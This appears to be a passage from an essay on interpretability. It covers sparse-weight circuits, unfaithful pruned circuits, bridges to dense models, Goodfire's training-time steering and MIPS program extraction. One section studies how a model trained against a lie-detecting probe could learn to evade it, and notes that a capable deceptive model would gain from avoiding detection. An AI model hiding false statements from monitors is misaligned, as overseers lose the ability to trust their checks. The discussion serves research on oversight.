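An attention head in a later layer carries the type to the end of the string. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one, then copies information, called the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit, the query is nearly constant, the key comes from the detector, and the value comes from the type neuron.

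With some invented numbers, suppose that the query is 5, and that the detector gives a key of 1 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. The head multiplies query and key, so the opening mark scores 5 and the others 0. Its share of the attention is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4e^0} = \frac{148.4}{152.4} \approx 0.97$$

When the type neuron is at +1, indicating a double mark, the head copies about +0.97 to the end of the string, which raises the score of a closing double mark. For a single mark, it copies −0.97, which has the opposite effect.

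A reader can check every connection in this account, and the connections are the model's own rather than a transcoder's. But the team spent roughly a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, removing leftover nodes by hand and patching activations to test their descriptions. They chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple. Even so, the main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in other text.

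### A mistake that the circuit predicts

The best evidence for these accounts comes from a different circuit, which determines whether to close a single list or a nested one. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting, so the circuit doesn't count the open brackets exactly.

Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.02 among 100 tokens, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it does. The team could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a simple list.

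The predicted failure on long lists is much stronger evidence than the circuit's accuracy on the original task, because many other methods would give the right answers for short lists without failing on long ones. The whole model made the predicted mistake too, not just the pruned circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they may use a similar method.

### Circuits that are small but wrong

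In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, although on one of three tasks only two of the sparse models did. The circuits looked readable, but Drori found that they could be inaccurate descriptions of the model.

In one test, the nonsense task was to output "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. The search can therefore combine parts of the model into a method that the model never used.

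Drori also found nodes that changed their meaning when the search removed the parts around them. In one case, an attention head attended to the character's name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The circuit still got the right answer because the only information left for the head to copy came from the name.

The most worrying result came from a task that required choosing the pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose correctly by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model and kept the 77 circuits that did the task well enough. Many of them used the second name and gave the wrong answer when both people had the same gender. The full model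 was right 81% of the time in those cases, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut.

Premise 2 describes this fault, which occurs here in a network designed for reverse engineering. The pruned circuit is a separate model after all, because it has fewer parts than the original and can reach the same outputs through different steps.

Drori's search set discarded activations to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful. The OpenAI team's predictions about long lists are also stronger evidence than a small circuit with a low loss. Drori blames the search method and does not conclude that sparse training is a bad idea. One reply to the post suggested a stricter search, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which supposedly irrelevant parts to remove. A circuit that relied on a lucky combination of deletions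 would probably fail this test.

Gao and colleagues had conceded that their circuits were not fully faithful by the strictest standards. For example, if a node supposedly means only that a variable contains text, any two activations with that meaning should be interchangeable, but for some tasks they were not.

Later work avoids the search by looking at single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This is encouraging because these explanations don't depend on deleting most of the network. But a weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so people would still have to work out how the weights act together.

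### What sparsity costs

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. The main reason is that the fastest circuits on AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they gain little when scattered entries are zero. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits are about 16 times as fast as the more flexible ones that could skip the zeros. The OpenAI team think that some of the extra computation is avoidable, but that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

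With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, since more connections are available during training. But the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their November 2026 review.

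Premise 5 requires an interpretable model that is equally accurate, but sets no limit on its cost. Few companies would regard a sparse model as an alternative at a thousand times the cost, and Leo Gao does not present it as one. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of sparse models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, and use them to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in larger dense models. This resembles Wentworth's reason for studying the elephant.

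### Bridges to dense models

The team also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. For part of the training, they ran hybrids that used the early layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other, and trained them to match the dense model's predictions.

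A researcher can then find a readable node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. The team gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single mark. When they sent this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

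With a bridge, though, the sparse model becomes a replacement model, and premises 1 and 2 apply to it as they do to a transcoder. The experiments show that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in ways that the bridge can match, but not that the dense model processes it by the same steps. The team calls these results preliminary, and suggests saving computation by training bridged models only on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) pursues the same goal by instead decomposing the weights of an existing dense transformer into sparse ones.

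### Steering what a model learns

The interpretability company Goodfire wants to use these tools during training to influence what a model learns. Its early 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, calls this intentional design. If a company trains a model on correct mathematical solutions written in the style of a pirate, the model will get better at mathematics but will also start talking like a pirate. Ordinary training offers no way to teach the mathematics without the style.

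Goodfire begins by estimating which features a training example would affect. Let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ in a sparse autoencoder, $a_{i,t}$ its activation at token $t$, and $g_t$ the gradient there, which shows how a small change to the activations would change the loss. The estimate for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

In the example, features for arithmetic and for pirate speech have large values, and so do some unexpected ones, such as a feature for encouraging language. A person, or another language model following written principles, could then choose which changes to keep.

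Removing the pirate direction from every update is the obvious way to keep a model from learning pirate speech, but according to Goodfire it eventually fails, because the examples still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. The company says it has better methods that training has not got around in its experiments so far. But it describes the field as at its very beginning, and developers could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as rewriting the examples.

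A common objection is that training against an interpretability tool may make the tool unreliable. For example, developers might use a probe that detects when a model is making something up, and penalise the model in training whenever the probe gives a high reading. The model could learn to stop inventing facts, or to keep inventing them but represent this in a way the probe misses. Developers would see low readings in both cases, so they could no longer use the probe to tell which had happened.

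Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method have this problem. In its work on reducing false statements, it therefore ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes an answer, the copy processes it, and the probe runs on the copy's activations. This way, the model can't avoid the probe by changing its own internal representations. Goodfire reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe could also still detect false statements in the trained model's own activations, which surprised the company.

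This arrangement closes only one of the loopholes. The model might still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy doesn't detect as false. Success with one kind of error is also little evidence of how the method would handle deception, where a capable model might gain much more by avoiding detection.

Goodfire also suggests using different tools for training and testing. Tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, could guide training, while slower ones, such as activation oracles, check the finished model. But if both rely on the same assumption about how models represent things, training could make both fail at once. Goodfire acknowledges that this limits how independent the tests can be.

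Intentional design does not make a model readable, even if it works well. Developers would have more reason to expect the model to behave well, but a loan applicant who asked why it refused her would be no better off. Researchers would still have to find the explanation after training, perhaps with tools that the training had made less reliable.

### Turning a network into a program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) went furthest towards making the explanation and the model the same thing. Its method, MIPS, trains a network on a task, automatically works out the network's algorithm and writes it as a Python program. People can then use the program instead of the network.

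MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a "hidden state", a set of numbers that summarises the items so far. It looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly and then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. Next, it tries to turn the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. For example, suppose a hidden state only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so we can write them as

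$$1.5 \times \{1, 2, 4, 5\} + 0.2$$

and treat the state as the whole number in the brackets. MIPS can now list what the network does in each state as a table, and it searches for the shortest formula that fits the table.

One network learned to add binary numbers, taking a digit from each number at a time. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits, the digit to write down and the carry. The program it produced adds the two digits to the carry from the previous column. It writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than one. This is how it adds 3 (011) and 1 (001), starting from the right:

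| Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 100, which is binary for 4. Nobody had given the network this method, which children learn for ordinary numbers. The researchers also used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, not just those in the test.

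Rudin's dilemma about completely faithful explanations isn't an objection to MIPS, which is meant to make the network unnecessary. As with AsymMirai, people can test the result directly, so it doesn't matter much whether the result describes the original network's steps correctly.

A program can still be hard to read, however. One task was to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the step that simplifies the weights, MIPS produced a program that kept five variables and updated them with lines such as "−b + c + 190". With that step, it produced a program that stored the last five numbers and added them. Both are short Python programs, but only the second would help most readers.

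MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that small networks had already learned perfectly. Some failures were near misses, where noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table. On other tasks, such as finding the most common number in a list, the networks used continuous quantities that don't reduce to whole numbers, so there was no table to extract.

LawrenceC's concession applies to the successes too, since a programmer could write any of these programs in a few minutes. The method would be far more valuable for a task that nobody knows how to program, such as reading a mammogram. But Mirai works with continuous quantities throughout and may contain no short program.
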